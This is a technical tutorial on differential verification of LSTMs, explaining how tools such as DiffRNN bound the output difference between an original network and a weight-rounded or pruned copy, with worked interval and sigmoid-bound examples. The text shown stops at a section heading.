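# Differential verification of LSTMs: bounding how far two networks' outputs can differ over a sequence

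## LSTMs, modified copies and the claim to be proved

Differential verification is a way of proving that two versions of a neural network give nearly the same output on every input in a chosen set. The networks here are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The design dates from the 1990s, and speech recognition, translation and text-to-speech systems have all used it. One version is the original trained network, and the other is a copy whose weights an engineer has changed, usually to reduce its size or the computation it needs.

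*DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first differential verification method for recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. The method succeeded on every test problem with LSTMs trained to recognise human activities, but on none with LSTMs trained to read handwritten digits. In both cases, success meant proving the same mathematical claim.

### Why engineers change a trained LSTM

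The usual reason for making a modified copy is to reduce size. An LSTM that reads 100 numbers per step and keeps a memory of 128 numbers has 117,248 weights and biases in its recurrent part. These take up about 469 kilobytes as 32-bit floating-point values and about 117 kilobytes as 8-bit integers. This is a small LSTM, and according to *A Survey on Methods and Theories of Quantized Neural Networks* (2018), models that handle complex sequences have millions of parameters, too many for embedded or mobile devices. Li and Alvarez (2021), in *On the quantization of recurrent neural networks*, also cite speed and power consumption, as well as the stricter constraint that some chips can only do integer arithmetic.

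To round the weights, Li and Alvarez divide the largest absolute value in a weight matrix by 127 and use the result as the step of a grid, so that each weight becomes a whole number of steps between −127 and 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.4837 becomes 48 steps, or 0.48, a change of −0.0037. No weight in that matrix changes by more than 0.005. Mohammadinejad and colleagues made a smaller change in their experiments, from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point weights. Pruning is a cruder change that deletes connections, which amounts to setting their weights to exactly 0. Engineers often retrain the remaining network.

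Each rounding error is small and known. We don't know how a hundred thousand of them together affect the output after the network has fed its slightly wrong memory back into itself several times. Li and Alvarez warn that the error can accumulate through the layers and along the sequence.

The common check is to run both networks on a sample of inputs and average the squared difference between their outputs. Suppose the outputs differ by 0.01 on 9,999 sequences and by 3 on one more. The mean squared error is then 0.001, which looks excellent. The sample could also have missed the bad sequence entirely. Mohammadinejad and colleagues point out that a statistic of this kind gives no worst-case guarantee.

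Comparing accuracy can also hide changes in a network's decisions, because newly correct decisions offset newly wrong ones. Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, rounded the weights of image classifiers to 6 bits. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set fell by only 0.29 percentage points, yet the decision changed for 5.3% of held-out images and for 24.5% of the images close to the boundary between two classes. Those networks were not LSTMs, but this offsetting does not depend on the type of network.

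*SimCert* (2026) provides probabilistic certificates of similarity for compressed networks, which may well be enough when rare exceptions are acceptable. Differential verification, as used here, allows no exceptions within the chosen set of inputs.

### The LSTM equations

At step $t$ an LSTM takes in an input vector $\mathbf{x}(t)$ together with two vectors from the step before: the cell state $\mathbf{c}(t-1)$, which is its memory proper, and the hidden state $\mathbf{h}(t-1)$, a gated version of that memory. In the form that DiffRNN handles, the computation is:

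$$\begin{aligned}
\text{input gate:}\quad & \mathbf{i}(t) = \sigma(W_{ih}\,\mathbf{h}(t-1) + W_{ix}\,\mathbf{x}(t) + \mathbf{b}_i)\\
\text{forget gate:}\quad & \mathbf{f}(t) = \sigma(W_{fh}\,\mathbf{h}(t-1) + W_{fx}\,\mathbf{x}(t) + \mathbf{b}_f)\\
\text{cell gate:}\quad & \mathbf{g}(t) = \tanh(W_{gh}\,\mathbf{h}(t-1) + W_{gx}\,\mathbf{x}(t) + \mathbf{b}_g)\\
\text{output gate:}\quad & \mathbf{o}(t) = \sigma(W_{oh}\,\mathbf{h}(t-1) + W_{ox}\,\mathbf{x}(t) + \mathbf{b}_o)\\
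\text{cell state:}\quad & \mathbf{c}(t) = \mathbf{i}(t)\odot\mathbf{g}(t) + \mathbf{f}(t)\odot\mathbf{c}(t-1)\\
\text{hidden state:}\quad & \mathbf{h}(t) = \mathbf{o}(t)\odot\tanh(\mathbf{c}(t))\\
\text{output:}\quad & \mathbf{y}(t) = W_{hy}\,\mathbf{h}(t) + \mathbf{b}_y
\end{aligned}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = e^u/(1+e^u)$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ turns it into one between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Each $W$ is a matrix of weights and each $\mathbf{b}$ a vector of biases. The weighted sum inside a $\sigma$ or $\tanh$ is that gate's pre-activation.

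In the cell-state line, an entry of $\mathbf{f}(t)$ close to 1 keeps the old memory entry, and one close to 0 erases it. The cell gate $\mathbf{g}(t)$ supplies new content, and the input gate sets how much of it enters. The output gate sets how much of the memory appears in $\mathbf{h}(t)$. With 128 memory entries and 100 inputs, each gate needs 128 × 128 weights for $\mathbf{h}$, 128 × 100 for $\mathbf{x}$ and 128 biases, so the four gates together have the 117,248 numbers counted earlier.

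Two steps written out in full show where a changed weight acts. Let the memory start empty, with $\mathbf{h}(0) = \mathbf{c}(0) = 0$. At step 1 the gates depend only on $\mathbf{x}(1)$, and the forget gate has nothing to forget:

$$\mathbf{c}(1) = \mathbf{i}(1)\odot\mathbf{g}(1), \qquad \mathbf{h}(1) = \mathbf{o}(1)\odot\tanh(\mathbf{c}(1)).$$

At step 2 the hidden state enters every gate. The input gate, for example, is $\mathbf{i}(2) = \sigma(W_{ih}\,\mathbf{h}(1) + W_{ix}\,\mathbf{x}(2) + \mathbf{b}_i)$, and the other three follow the same pattern. Then

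$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{c}(2) &= \mathbf{i}(2)\odot\mathbf{g}(2) + \mathbf{f}(2)\odot\mathbf{i}(1)\odot\mathbf{g}(1),\\
\mathbf{h}(2) &= \mathbf{o}(2)\odot\tanh(\mathbf{c}(2)),\\
\mathbf{y}(2) &= W_{hy}\,\mathbf{h}(2) + \mathbf{b}_y.
\end{aligned}$$

Both steps use the same matrices, so rounding a single weight in $W_{ix}$ affects both. Step 1 also affects step 2 directly through the cell state, which is scaled by the forget gate, and through the hidden state, which enters all four pre-activations. The modified copy's gates at step 2 therefore differ from the original's because both their weights and the hidden state they receive have changed.

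### The formal claim

The original network $f$ and the copy $f'$ receive the same sequence $\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{x}(1), \dots, \mathbf{x}(T))$, and each maps the whole sequence to the output after the last step. The two networks have the same number of units and the same connections, and differ only in the values of their weights. A pruned copy fits this description if its deleted connections are treated as having weight zero.

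The sequences come from an input region $X$. Usually $X$ is a box, with one interval for each input value at each step, for instance all sequences in which every value stays within 1% of its full range from a recorded example. The claim is then

$$|f'_k(\mathbf{x}) - f_k(\mathbf{x})| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \in X \text{ and every output } k.$$

Two networks that satisfy the claim are ε-equivalent on $X$. The quantity inside the bars is the difference $\delta_k$, always the copy's value minus the original's. The same notation works for any gate or state inside the network. Mohammadinejad and colleagues write the claim with a strict "<", and a proof of that version also proves this one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) allows other measures of distance between two output vectors.

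Differential verification compares two networks at each input in a set. Most work on neural network verification instead concerns robustness, which also involves a set of inputs but is about what happens to one network when its input shifts. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) draw the same distinction in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*.

Testing can't prove the claim. The activity-recognition data that Mohammadinejad and colleagues used has 561 input values per example, so a box around one example has $2^{561}$ corners, or roughly $10^{169}$. Even testing every corner wouldn't be enough, because the largest difference may occur elsewhere in the box.

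The claim is about $f$ and $f'$ as functions on real numbers, but a device computes with floating-point or integer values and adds its own rounding. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) distinguishes the idealised network from its 32-bit implementation for this reason. The difference matters more for an integer-only LSTM of the kind Li and Alvarez describe, which rounds gates and states as well as weights, so a proof that accounts only for changed weights doesn't cover it.

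### "Proved", "unknown" and the arithmetic behind them

A verifier such as DiffRNN can't test every input in $X$, so for each output it computes an interval that is certain to contain every difference those inputs can produce. Such a bound is called sound, although it may be wider than necessary. If every interval fits between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the verifier returns "proved". Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

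The simplest way to get sound bounds is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range and computes with the ranges. Its rule for subtraction is

$$[a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d,\; b - c].$$

Mohammadinejad and colleagues give a small example of how this goes wrong, and it works well as a toy pair of networks. Let the original compute $4x$ and the copy $5x$, for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The true difference is $5x - 4x = x$, which never leaves $[-1, 1]$, so the claim holds with $\varepsilon = 1$. Interval arithmetic first works out the two ranges, $[-5, 5]$ and $[-4, 4]$, and then subtracts them:

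$$[-5, 5] - [-4, 4] = [-9, 9].$$

A verifier that used this bound would return "unknown" for every $\varepsilon$ below 9. The bound is correct, but 8 of the 9 units on each side are slack, meaning width added by the analysis that no real input reaches. To get a difference of 9, the copy would have to output 5, which requires $x = 1$, while the original outputs −4, which requires $x = -1$. Both networks receive the same $x$, but the two ranges don't record this.

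Symbolic bounds preserve the two values' shared dependence on $x$. The analysis stores the expressions $5x$ and $4x$ instead of the ranges $[-5, 5]$ and $[-4, 4]$. It subtracts the expressions to get $x$, then substitutes the range of $x$, which gives the exact answer, $[-1, 1]$.

Nothing so clean is available once the network applies a curved function. Plain intervals still pass through $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ easily, because both functions always increase: if $u$ lies in $[a, b]$, then $\tanh(u)$ lies in $[\tanh(a), \tanh(b)]$. A linear expression, though, doesn't stay linear after a $\tanh$. The usual remedy is a linear relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose the curve over the range in question. For $u$ in $[-1, 1]$, one valid pair is

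$$0.42u - 0.342 \;\le\; \tanh(u) \;\le\; 0.42u + 0.342.$$

At $u = 0$ the true value is 0, but the lines allow anything from −0.342 to 0.342. For the narrower range $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the lines $0.99u \pm 0.0007$ are valid bounds, and they are nearly 500 times closer together. So the slack depends heavily on how wide the incoming range is, which is a problem for a network that feeds its own values back into itself.

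"Unknown" can mean either that some sequence in $X$ pushes the outputs more than ε apart, or that the claim is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The verifier can't tell which. Showing that the claim is false requires a counterexample, a sequence in $X$ on which the two networks' outputs differ by more than ε, and DiffRNN doesn't report counterexamples. For the toy pair, plain interval arithmetic answers "unknown" at both $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, although the input $x = 0.8$ is a counterexample at 0.5 and none exists at 2.

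DiffRNN is sound but not complete, meaning that it can't eventually prove every true claim. One reason to accept this is that the problem is hard even for feed-forward networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, u)$ and so consist of straight pieces. Teuber and colleagues cite a proof that deciding ε-equivalence for these networks is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a false claim has a short refutation, namely the counterexample, but no known algorithm settles every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the networks. The theorem doesn't formally extend to LSTMs, but there is little reason to expect them to be easier, since they use curved functions and products. After an inconclusive attempt, the tool of Teuber and colleagues cuts the input region in half and tries each half separately. This often helps, but they still can't guarantee completeness.

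### What ε gives a classifier

A classifier has one output score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. A bound on score differences isn't yet a statement about classes, but the step between them is short. Let $k$ be the original's top class on some input and $j$ any other class. By the definition of the differences,

$$y'_k - y'_j = (y_k - y_j) + (\delta_k - \delta_j).$$

ε-equivalence means that $\delta_k$ is at least $-\varepsilon$ and $\delta_j$ at most $\varepsilon$, so the last bracket is at least $-2\varepsilon$. If the original's top score leads every other score by more than $2\varepsilon$, the right-hand side stays positive for every $j$, and the copy chooses $k$ as well. *MCEL* (2026) calls the lead of the largest output over the second largest the classification margin, and Kiselev states the same $2\varepsilon$ condition for the correct label.

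With a smaller lead, the class can change. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the original's two best scores are 3.00 and 2.90. The copy may output 2.92 and 2.98, which changes each score by only 0.08 but makes the other class win. Teuber and colleagues note that ε-equivalent networks can disagree on the class like this. They also treat class agreement as a property to verify directly. Class agreement doesn't imply ε-equivalence either. A copy that added 5 to every score would always choose the same class as the original, but it would not be ε-equivalent for any ε below 5.

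This suggests which values of $\varepsilon$ are worth proving. According to Mohammadinejad and colleagues, their digit classifiers typically produce scores between −10 and 10, and their activity classifiers scores between −20 and 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the original needs a lead of just over 0.2, which is small on either scale. With $\varepsilon = 10$, it would need a lead of more than 20, which is impossible for digit scores in that range, so the proof could not guarantee that the two networks choose the same digit.

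To conclude that the networks agree on all of $X$, we also need to prove that the original's lead exceeds $2\varepsilon$ everywhere in $X$, which takes a separate analysis of the original alone. A single input is easier to check because the argument is symmetric. If the copy's top score leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, the original would have chosen the same class. A phone that runs only the copy can check that lead on each input, provided the input lies in $X$ and the phone's rounding is negligible.

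A proof of equivalence doesn't show that the original is a good network. If the original labels someone walking downstairs as walking upstairs, by a wide margin, an ε-equivalent copy does the same. Equivalence is appealing because it is easy to state, whereas specifying what a network is supposed to do is, as Teuber and colleagues observe, a largely unsolved problem. Once equivalence is proved, what people have already established about the original also holds for the copy, in slightly weaker form. If they have shown that one of the original's scores never exceeds 5 on $X$, the copy's corresponding score never exceeds $5 + \varepsilon$ there.

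## Two identical networks: why subtracting separate output ranges fails

A network and an exact copy of itself should be the easiest pair to verify, because the difference between their outputs is always 0. Mohammadinejad and colleagues used such a pair of recurrent networks as a test. They joined the two into one larger network that feeds the same sequence to both and outputs $f'(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x})$, then tried to prove that this output stays below ε.

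Joining the networks makes it possible to attempt the proof with a tool built for a single network. The tool used was POPQORN (2019), which measures a recurrent network's robustness by enclosing its outputs between linear bounds. POPQORN could not prove the claim for any ε below 2.0, whereas DiffRNN proved it for every ε above 0.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues don't give the size of the networks or the input region for this test, so the figure of 2.0 isn't a general measure of POPQORN's error. It is still a clear failure, because the correct answer is 0. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) had already reported that two tools for feed-forward networks failed the same test, so the problem isn't limited to POPQORN.

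### Where the shared input drops out

Subtracting the separate output ranges of two identical networks gives a bound that extends the full width of one network's range on each side of zero. If the output varies from 3 to 8 over the input region, the computed bound on the difference is $[-5, 5]$.

The joined network is meant to avoid this problem. Its input appears only once, so symbolic expressions for the two halves can cancel, just as $5x - 4x$ reduced to $x$. The cancellation is exact for purely linear networks but fails at the first curved function.

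Take one neuron that computes $\tanh(u)$ for $u$ in $[-1, 1]$, and its twin in the other half, which computes $\tanh(u)$ for the same $u$. Plain intervals put the difference in $[-1.52, 1.52]$. A linear relaxation does better. Over this range the lines $0.82u \pm 0.059$ enclose the curve, and they are much closer together than the pair used earlier. The largest possible difference is then the upper line for one twin minus the lower line for the other:

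$$(0.82u + 0.059) - (0.82u - 0.059) = 0.118.$$

The terms in $u$ cancel, but the gaps between the upper and lower lines remain, because the analysis has to allow for one network's value being on the upper line while the other's is on the lower. In reality the two values are equal, since both networks compute the same function of the same number. Better lines would shrink the 0.118, but no pair of lines can bring it to 0 over a range where the curve bends.

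These gaps add up, so if 17 such neurons feed the output with weights of 1 or −1, the bound on the difference reaches $17 \times 0.118 \approx 2.0$ after a single step.

The underlying problem is that a single-network tool does not pair each neuron with its counterpart in the other network. In the joined network, the two are just neurons in the same layer, and the tool relaxes each separately.

### Passing a difference through the weights

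DiffRNN's remedy is to match each neuron with its counterpart and keep an interval for their difference, from the first step to the last. The method is easiest to follow in a simple ("vanilla") recurrent network, which has a hidden state but no gates and no cell state:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{a}(t) &= W_{hh}\,\mathbf{h}(t-1) + W_{hx}\,\mathbf{x}(t) + \mathbf{b}_h\\
\mathbf{h}(t) &= \sigma(\mathbf{a}(t))\\
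\mathbf{y}(T) &= W_{hy}\,\mathbf{h}(T) + \mathbf{b}_y
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(t)$ is the pre-activation. The copy has the same equations with primed weights and values. Both networks start from the same hidden state, so $\delta^h(0) = 0$.

At each step, the difference has to pass through a multiplication by weights. Both factors may have changed: the copy multiplies its own hidden state $\mathbf{h}'$ by its own weights $W'$. Adding and subtracting the mixed product $W'\mathbf{h}$ separates the two changes:

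$$\begin{aligned}
W'\mathbf{h}' - W\mathbf{h} &= (W'\mathbf{h}' - W'\mathbf{h}) + (W'\mathbf{h} - W\mathbf{h})\\
&= W'\delta^h + (W' - W)\,\mathbf{h}.
\end{aligned}$$

This identity is exact. The term $W'\delta^h$ is the difference carried over from earlier steps, multiplied by the copy's weights. The term $(W' - W)\,\mathbf{h}$ is the difference introduced at this step by applying the change in weights to the original's hidden state.

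The weight rounded earlier from 0.4837 to 0.48 shows how much the identity helps. Suppose the hidden value it multiplies lies in $[0, 1]$ in both networks, and the difference between the two hidden values lies in $[-0.01, 0.01]$. The identity gives

$$0.48 \times [-0.01, 0.01] - 0.0037 \times [0, 1] = [-0.0085, 0.0048].$$

Subtracting the separate ranges gives $[0, 0.48] - [0, 0.4837] = [-0.4837, 0.48]$, which is about 70 times as wide.

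The same identity applies to the input, where it becomes even simpler. Both networks receive the same $\mathbf{x}(t)$, so the inherited difference is exactly 0 and only the new term remains. The full difference between the two pre-activations is therefore

$$\delta^a(t) = W'_{hh}\,\delta^h(t-1) + (W'_{hh} - W_{hh})\,\mathbf{h}(t-1) + (W'_{hx} - W_{hx})\,\mathbf{x}(t).$$

This step of the proof uses the fact that both networks receive the same input, which a method that works with two separate output ranges cannot do. Mohammadinejad and colleagues consider copies in which only the weights change. If an engineer rounds the biases too, the formula needs one more term, the constant $\mathbf{b}'_h - \mathbf{b}_h$.

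The formula still contains the original network's hidden state, so DiffRNN also needs a range for that, which it gets from POPQORN. A loose range widens the resulting bound less here than in the joined network, because the formula multiplies it by the change in the weights rather than by the weights themselves.

### Passing a difference through the sigmoid

The next operation is the curved one. Write $x$ for the original's pre-activation at some neuron and $d$ for the difference, so that the copy's pre-activation is $x + d$. (This $x$ is a value inside the network, not the input sequence.) The difference between the two neurons' outputs is

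$$F(x, d) = \sigma(x + d) - \sigma(x).$$

We know an interval for each variable, $x \in [x_l, x_u]$ and $d \in [d_l, d_u]$, and need the smallest and largest values of $F$ over the rectangle these intervals form. A numerical optimiser could search for them, but Mohammadinejad and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation at run time. The shape of the sigmoid makes the search unnecessary.

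Since $\sigma$ is increasing, a larger $d$ makes $\sigma(x + d)$ larger and does not change $\sigma(x)$, so $F$ increases with $d$ at every $x$. The minimum over the rectangle is therefore at $d = d_l$ and the maximum at $d = d_u$, which leaves only $x$ to vary.

For a fixed $d$, the rate at which $F$ changes with $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = \sigma'(x + d) - \sigma'(x),$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. That slope is steepest at 0, where it equals 1/4, and falls off equally on both sides. So $F$ rises with $x$ whenever $x + d$ is closer to 0 than $x$ is. For positive $d$, this happens when $x$ is below $-d/2$. Above that point $F$ falls. At the peak itself, the two pre-activations are $-d/2$ and $d/2$, on opposite sides of 0 and equally far from it, and because $\sigma(-u) = 1 - \sigma(u)$,

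$$F(-d/2,\, d) = \sigma(d/2) - \sigma(-d/2) = 2\sigma(d/2) - 1 = \tanh(d/4).$$

When $d$ is negative, $F$ is negative everywhere and reaches its minimum at $x = -d/2$, where its value is again $\tanh(d/4)$.

All that remains is to check where the interval for $x$ lies relative to the turning point. There are three possible positions, two signs of $d$ and two bounds to compute, which makes the 12 cases in DiffRNN's algorithm:

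| Bound to compute | $[x_l, x_u]$ entirely below $-d/2$ | $[x_l, x_u]$ contains $-d/2$ | $[x_l, x_u]$ entirely above $-d/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, $d = d_u \ge 0$ | $F$ at $x_u$ | $\tanh(d_u/4)$ | $F$ at $x_l$ |
| Maximum, $d = d_u < 0$ | $F$ at $x_l$ | larger of the values at $x_l$ and $x_u$ | $F$ at $x_u$ |
| Minimum, $d = d_l \ge 0$ | $F$ at $x_l$ | smaller of the values at $x_l$ and $x_u$ | $F$ at $x_u$ |
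| Minimum, $d = d_l < 0$ | $F$ at $x_u$ | $\tanh(d_l/4)$ | $F$ at $x_l$ |

Each case needs at most two evaluations of $F$.

As an example, let $x$ lie in $[-2, 2]$ and $d$ in $[0.1, 0.2]$. With separate ranges, the copy's pre-activation lies in $[-1.9, 2.2]$, and the bound on the difference is

$$[\sigma(-1.9), \sigma(2.2)] - [\sigma(-2), \sigma(2)] \approx [0.130, 0.900] - [0.119, 0.881] \approx [-0.75, 0.78].$$

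The direct bound has its maximum at $d = 0.2$. The turning point, −0.1, lies inside $[-2, 2]$, so the maximum is $\tanh(0.05) \approx 0.050$. The minimum occurs at $d = 0.1$ and at one end of the range for $x$. The value is 0.0109 at $x = -2$ and 0.0101 at $x = 2$, so the minimum is about 0.010. The direct bound is $[0.010, 0.050]$, about 38 times narrower than the separate one. It also proves that the copy's neuron always gives the higher value, which the separate bound does not.

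The bound tightens further when the neuron is saturated, meaning that its pre-activation is far from 0 and the sigmoid is nearly flat. With the same $d$ but $x$ in $[3, 5]$, the largest difference is about 0.008. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a cruder bound on the output difference is $d/4$, which gives 0.05 in both cases.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues note that the same 12 cases work for $\tanh$. The turning point is in the same place, but the peak is higher. It equals $2\tanh(d/2)$, which is 0.199 for $d = 0.2$, compared with 0.050 for the sigmoid. Near 0, a sigmoid reduces a small difference to about a quarter of its size, while $\tanh$ preserves almost all of it.

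These two rules explain DiffRNN's result on identical networks. The initial difference and every weight change are 0, so $\delta^a(1) = 0$. Then $F(x, 0) = \sigma(x) - \sigma(x) = 0$ for every $x$, however wide its range. The next step therefore also starts from a difference of 0, and the difference stays 0 through to the output. Differential zonotopes, a later way of tracking differences in feed-forward networks, also return exactly $[0, 0]$ in a worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). The design therefore guarantees a pass on this test. The test is good at exposing methods that ignore that both networks receive the same input, but passing it is little evidence of how tight the bounds will be when the weights differ.

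### Two steps with rounded weights

In a small example with a single neuron, the original network computes $a(t) = 1.3\,h(t-1) + 0.8\,x(t)$ and $h(t) = \sigma(a(t))$, starting from $h(0) = 0$, and outputs $h(2)$. The copy is the same network with both weights rounded to 1. The inputs $x(1)$ and $x(2)$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$.

At step 1 the only difference comes from the input weight:

$$\delta^a(1) = 0.2\,x(1) \in [-0.2, 0.2].$$

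The original network's pre-activation lies in $[-0.8, 0.8]$. This range contains the turning points for both ends of that interval, so $\delta^h(1)$ lies between $-\tanh(0.05)$ and $\tanh(0.05)$, or about $[-0.050, 0.050]$.

At step 2 all three terms of the formula are present. The original's hidden value $h(1)$ lies in $[0.31, 0.69]$, which gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta^a(2) &= 1 \times \delta^h(1) - 0.3\,h(1) + 0.2\,x(2)\\
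&\in [-0.050, 0.050] + [-0.207, -0.093] + [-0.2, 0.2]\\
&= [-0.457, 0.157].
\end{aligned}$$

The original's pre-activation now lies in about $[-0.40, 1.70]$. It again contains both turning points, so the output difference lies between $-\tanh(0.457/4)$ and $\tanh(0.157/4)$. The three ways of describing the final difference compare as follows:

| | Interval for the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges | $[-0.520, 0.448]$ |
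| Direct differences | $[-0.114, 0.039]$ |
| True range (computed numerically) | about $[-0.091, 0.012]$ |

So the direct method proves ε-equivalence for $\varepsilon = 0.12$, and separate ranges need an ε of at least 0.52.

The direct bound isn't exact either. At step 1, an output difference of 0.050 would require a pre-activation of −0.1 and a pre-activation difference of 0.2 at the same time. But a pre-activation difference of 0.2 requires $x(1) = 1$, and at that input the pre-activation is 0.8 and the true output difference is 0.041. The sigmoid rule misses this because it lets the pre-activation $x$ and the difference $d$ vary independently, although both depend on the same input. Subtracting separate output ranges makes the same mistake with whole output values. Here the mistake involves only small differences, so it loosens the bound by only 0.009.

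Interval arithmetic loses precision in a similar way when it combines differences from separate neurons. Suppose the differences between the two networks at two hidden neurons are always equal and lie somewhere in $[0.01, 0.05]$, and the next layer subtracts one neuron from the other. The true difference in the result is 0, but interval arithmetic gives $[-0.04, 0.04]$. Identical networks avoid both losses only because all their difference intervals have zero width.

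Mohammadinejad and colleagues illustrate their method on a slightly larger case, a simple recurrent network with two sigmoid neurons that reads a sequence of two inputs and gives one output. The copy's weights are again rounded to the nearest whole number, which can change a weight by as much as 0.5 and is much harsher than the 16-bit rounding in their experiments. POPQORN, applied to the joined network, bounds the output difference by $[-1.91, 1.93]$, and DiffRNN bounds it by $[-0.34, 0.54]$. If the requirement were $\varepsilon = 1$, for example, DiffRNN would prove it, while POPQORN would return "unknown".

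POPQORN's interval is almost symmetric about 0, as expected from subtracting two similar ranges. Mohammadinejad and colleagues also attribute the interval to combining the lower end of one output range with the upper end of the other. If so, the two output ranges must be 1.92 wide on average, and the interval mostly reflects their width. DiffRNN's interval extends further above 0 than below, so it retains some information about the direction of the change. Since both bounds are sound, the true difference must lie within $[-0.34, 0.54]$, though we can't tell from the two intervals alone how much of that range is slack.

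A small feed-forward example isolates the benefit of tracking differences at the hidden neurons. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, compare two copies of one network on inputs that are close together rather than equal. The network has two inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and computes

$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \max(0,\; x_1 + 0.5x_2)\\
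h_2 &= \max(0,\; -0.5x_1 + x_2)\\
y &= \max(0,\; h_1 - h_2).
\end{aligned}$$

Each input may differ by up to 0.1 between the copies. The exact range of the output difference is $[-0.2, 0.2]$.

If the analysis works layer by layer and links the copies only at the input and output, it bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $[0, 1.5]$ in each copy. Each output then also lies in $[0, 1.5]$, so the difference lies in $[-1.5, 1.5]$, which is 7.5 times too wide. The bound is much tighter if the analysis also tracks how much $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ between the copies. The weighted sums can differ by at most $0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15$, and $\max(0, u)$ never enlarges a difference, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each differ by at most 0.15 and the output by at most 0.3, which is 1.5 times the exact value.

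Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear relaxations instead of layer-by-layer ranges. The overestimate was 10.9 times without the hidden differences and 1.38 times with them. Within each comparison the network, inputs and approximation technique were the same, so the improvement comes from linking the hidden neurons. The inputs to the two copies weren't equal, which suggests that the benefit depends on tracking how close the two computations stay, and that a shared input is the case where they start at distance 0.

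## One step of an LSTM with changed weights: bounding differences of products

In a simple recurrent network, the original neuron's pre-activation and the difference between the two pre-activations determine how far apart two matched neurons are. An LSTM also multiplies its gates by other values, so the difference between two matched products depends on the size of the factors as well as on how much they change. Suppose rounding raises a forget gate by 0.005. Its product with the previous cell state then changes by 0.0025 if that state is 0.5, but by 0.025 if it is 5. Gates stay between 0 and 1, but cell states can go outside that range.

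DiffRNN handles everything before the multiplication as in a simple recurrent network. It applies the weight formula from the previous section to each of the four gates, which gives an interval for each pre-activation difference. POPQORN provides ranges for the original network's values. The sigmoid rule with its 12 cases is no longer enough, because the sigmoid is now one factor of a product.

### Splitting eight quantities into two groups of four

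Take a single memory entry at step $t$. Let $a_f$, $a_i$ and $a_g$ be the original's pre-activations for the forget, input and cell gates, let $c$ be the old cell state $c(t-1)$, and write $\delta$ with the matching subscript for each difference. The difference in the new cell state is

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta^c(t) ={}& \big[\sigma(a_f + \delta_f)(c + \delta_c) - \sigma(a_f)\,c\big]\\
&+ \big[\sigma(a_i + \delta_i)\tanh(a_g + \delta_g) - \sigma(a_i)\tanh(a_g)\big].
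\end{aligned}$$

The two brackets together contain eight variables, four values and four differences. Mohammadinejad and colleagues considered it practically infeasible to work out every case for eight variables in advance, so DiffRNN searches for the extremes numerically while it runs. To make the search manageable, it bounds each four-variable bracket separately and adds the results. The first bracket is the forget part, which covers the memory that the LSTM keeps, and the second is the input part, which covers the new content.

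With general variable names, the two functions to bound are

$$\begin{aligned}
P(x, d_x, y, d_y) &= \sigma(x + d_x)(y + d_y) - \sigma(x)\,y,\\
Q(x, d_x, y, d_y) &= \sigma(x + d_x)\tanh(y + d_y) - \sigma(x)\tanh(y).
\end{aligned}$$

The hidden state needs no third function, because $h(t) = \sigma(a_o)\tanh(c(t))$ has the same form as the input part:

| Difference to bound | Function | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
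| Forget part of the cell state | $P$ | forget-gate pre-activation | old cell state |
| Input part of the cell state | $Q$ | input-gate pre-activation | cell-gate pre-activation |
| Hidden state | $Q$ | output-gate pre-activation | new cell state |

In each row, $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the differences in $x$ and $y$ between the two networks.

### Why each extreme lies at an end of the range of $d_y$

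Rearranging $P$ removes one variable from the search:

$$P = \big(\sigma(x + d_x) - \sigma(x)\big)\,y + \sigma(x + d_x)\,d_y.$$

Only the last term contains $d_y$, and a sigmoid is always positive, so $P$ increases with $d_y$ for any values of the other three variables. Its maximum therefore lies at the upper end of the range of $d_y$ and its minimum at the lower end. The same is true of $Q$, since $\tanh(y + d_y)$ increases with $d_y$ and has a positive coefficient. DiffRNN therefore fixes $d_y$ at these endpoints and searches over the other three variables.

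It can't fix $d_x$ in the same way. The rate at which $P$ changes with $d_x$ is $\sigma'(x + d_x)(y + d_y)$, which has the same sign as the copy's old cell state. If that state can be positive or negative, a more open forget gate can increase or decrease the difference.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues stop at three variables, but the forget part can be reduced further. Once $d_y$ is fixed, $P$ is linear in $y$, so its extremes lie at the ends of the range of $y$ too. With $y$ and $d_y$ both fixed, the sign of $y + d_y$ determines which end of the range of $d_x$ to use. Only $x$ remains. Any turning point satisfies

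$$\sigma'(x + d_x)(y + d_y) = \sigma'(x)\,y,$$

and this equation has at most one solution unless $P$ does not depend on $x$ at all, because the ratio $\sigma'(x)/\sigma'(x + d_x)$ moves steadily in one direction as $x$ grows. So the exact maximum takes at most six evaluations: two ends for $y$, each with two ends and perhaps one turning point for $x$. DiffRNN's search isn't strictly necessary here. It has a better justification for $Q$, where $\tanh$ makes the function curved in $y$ as well as in $x$.

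### The forget part with numbers

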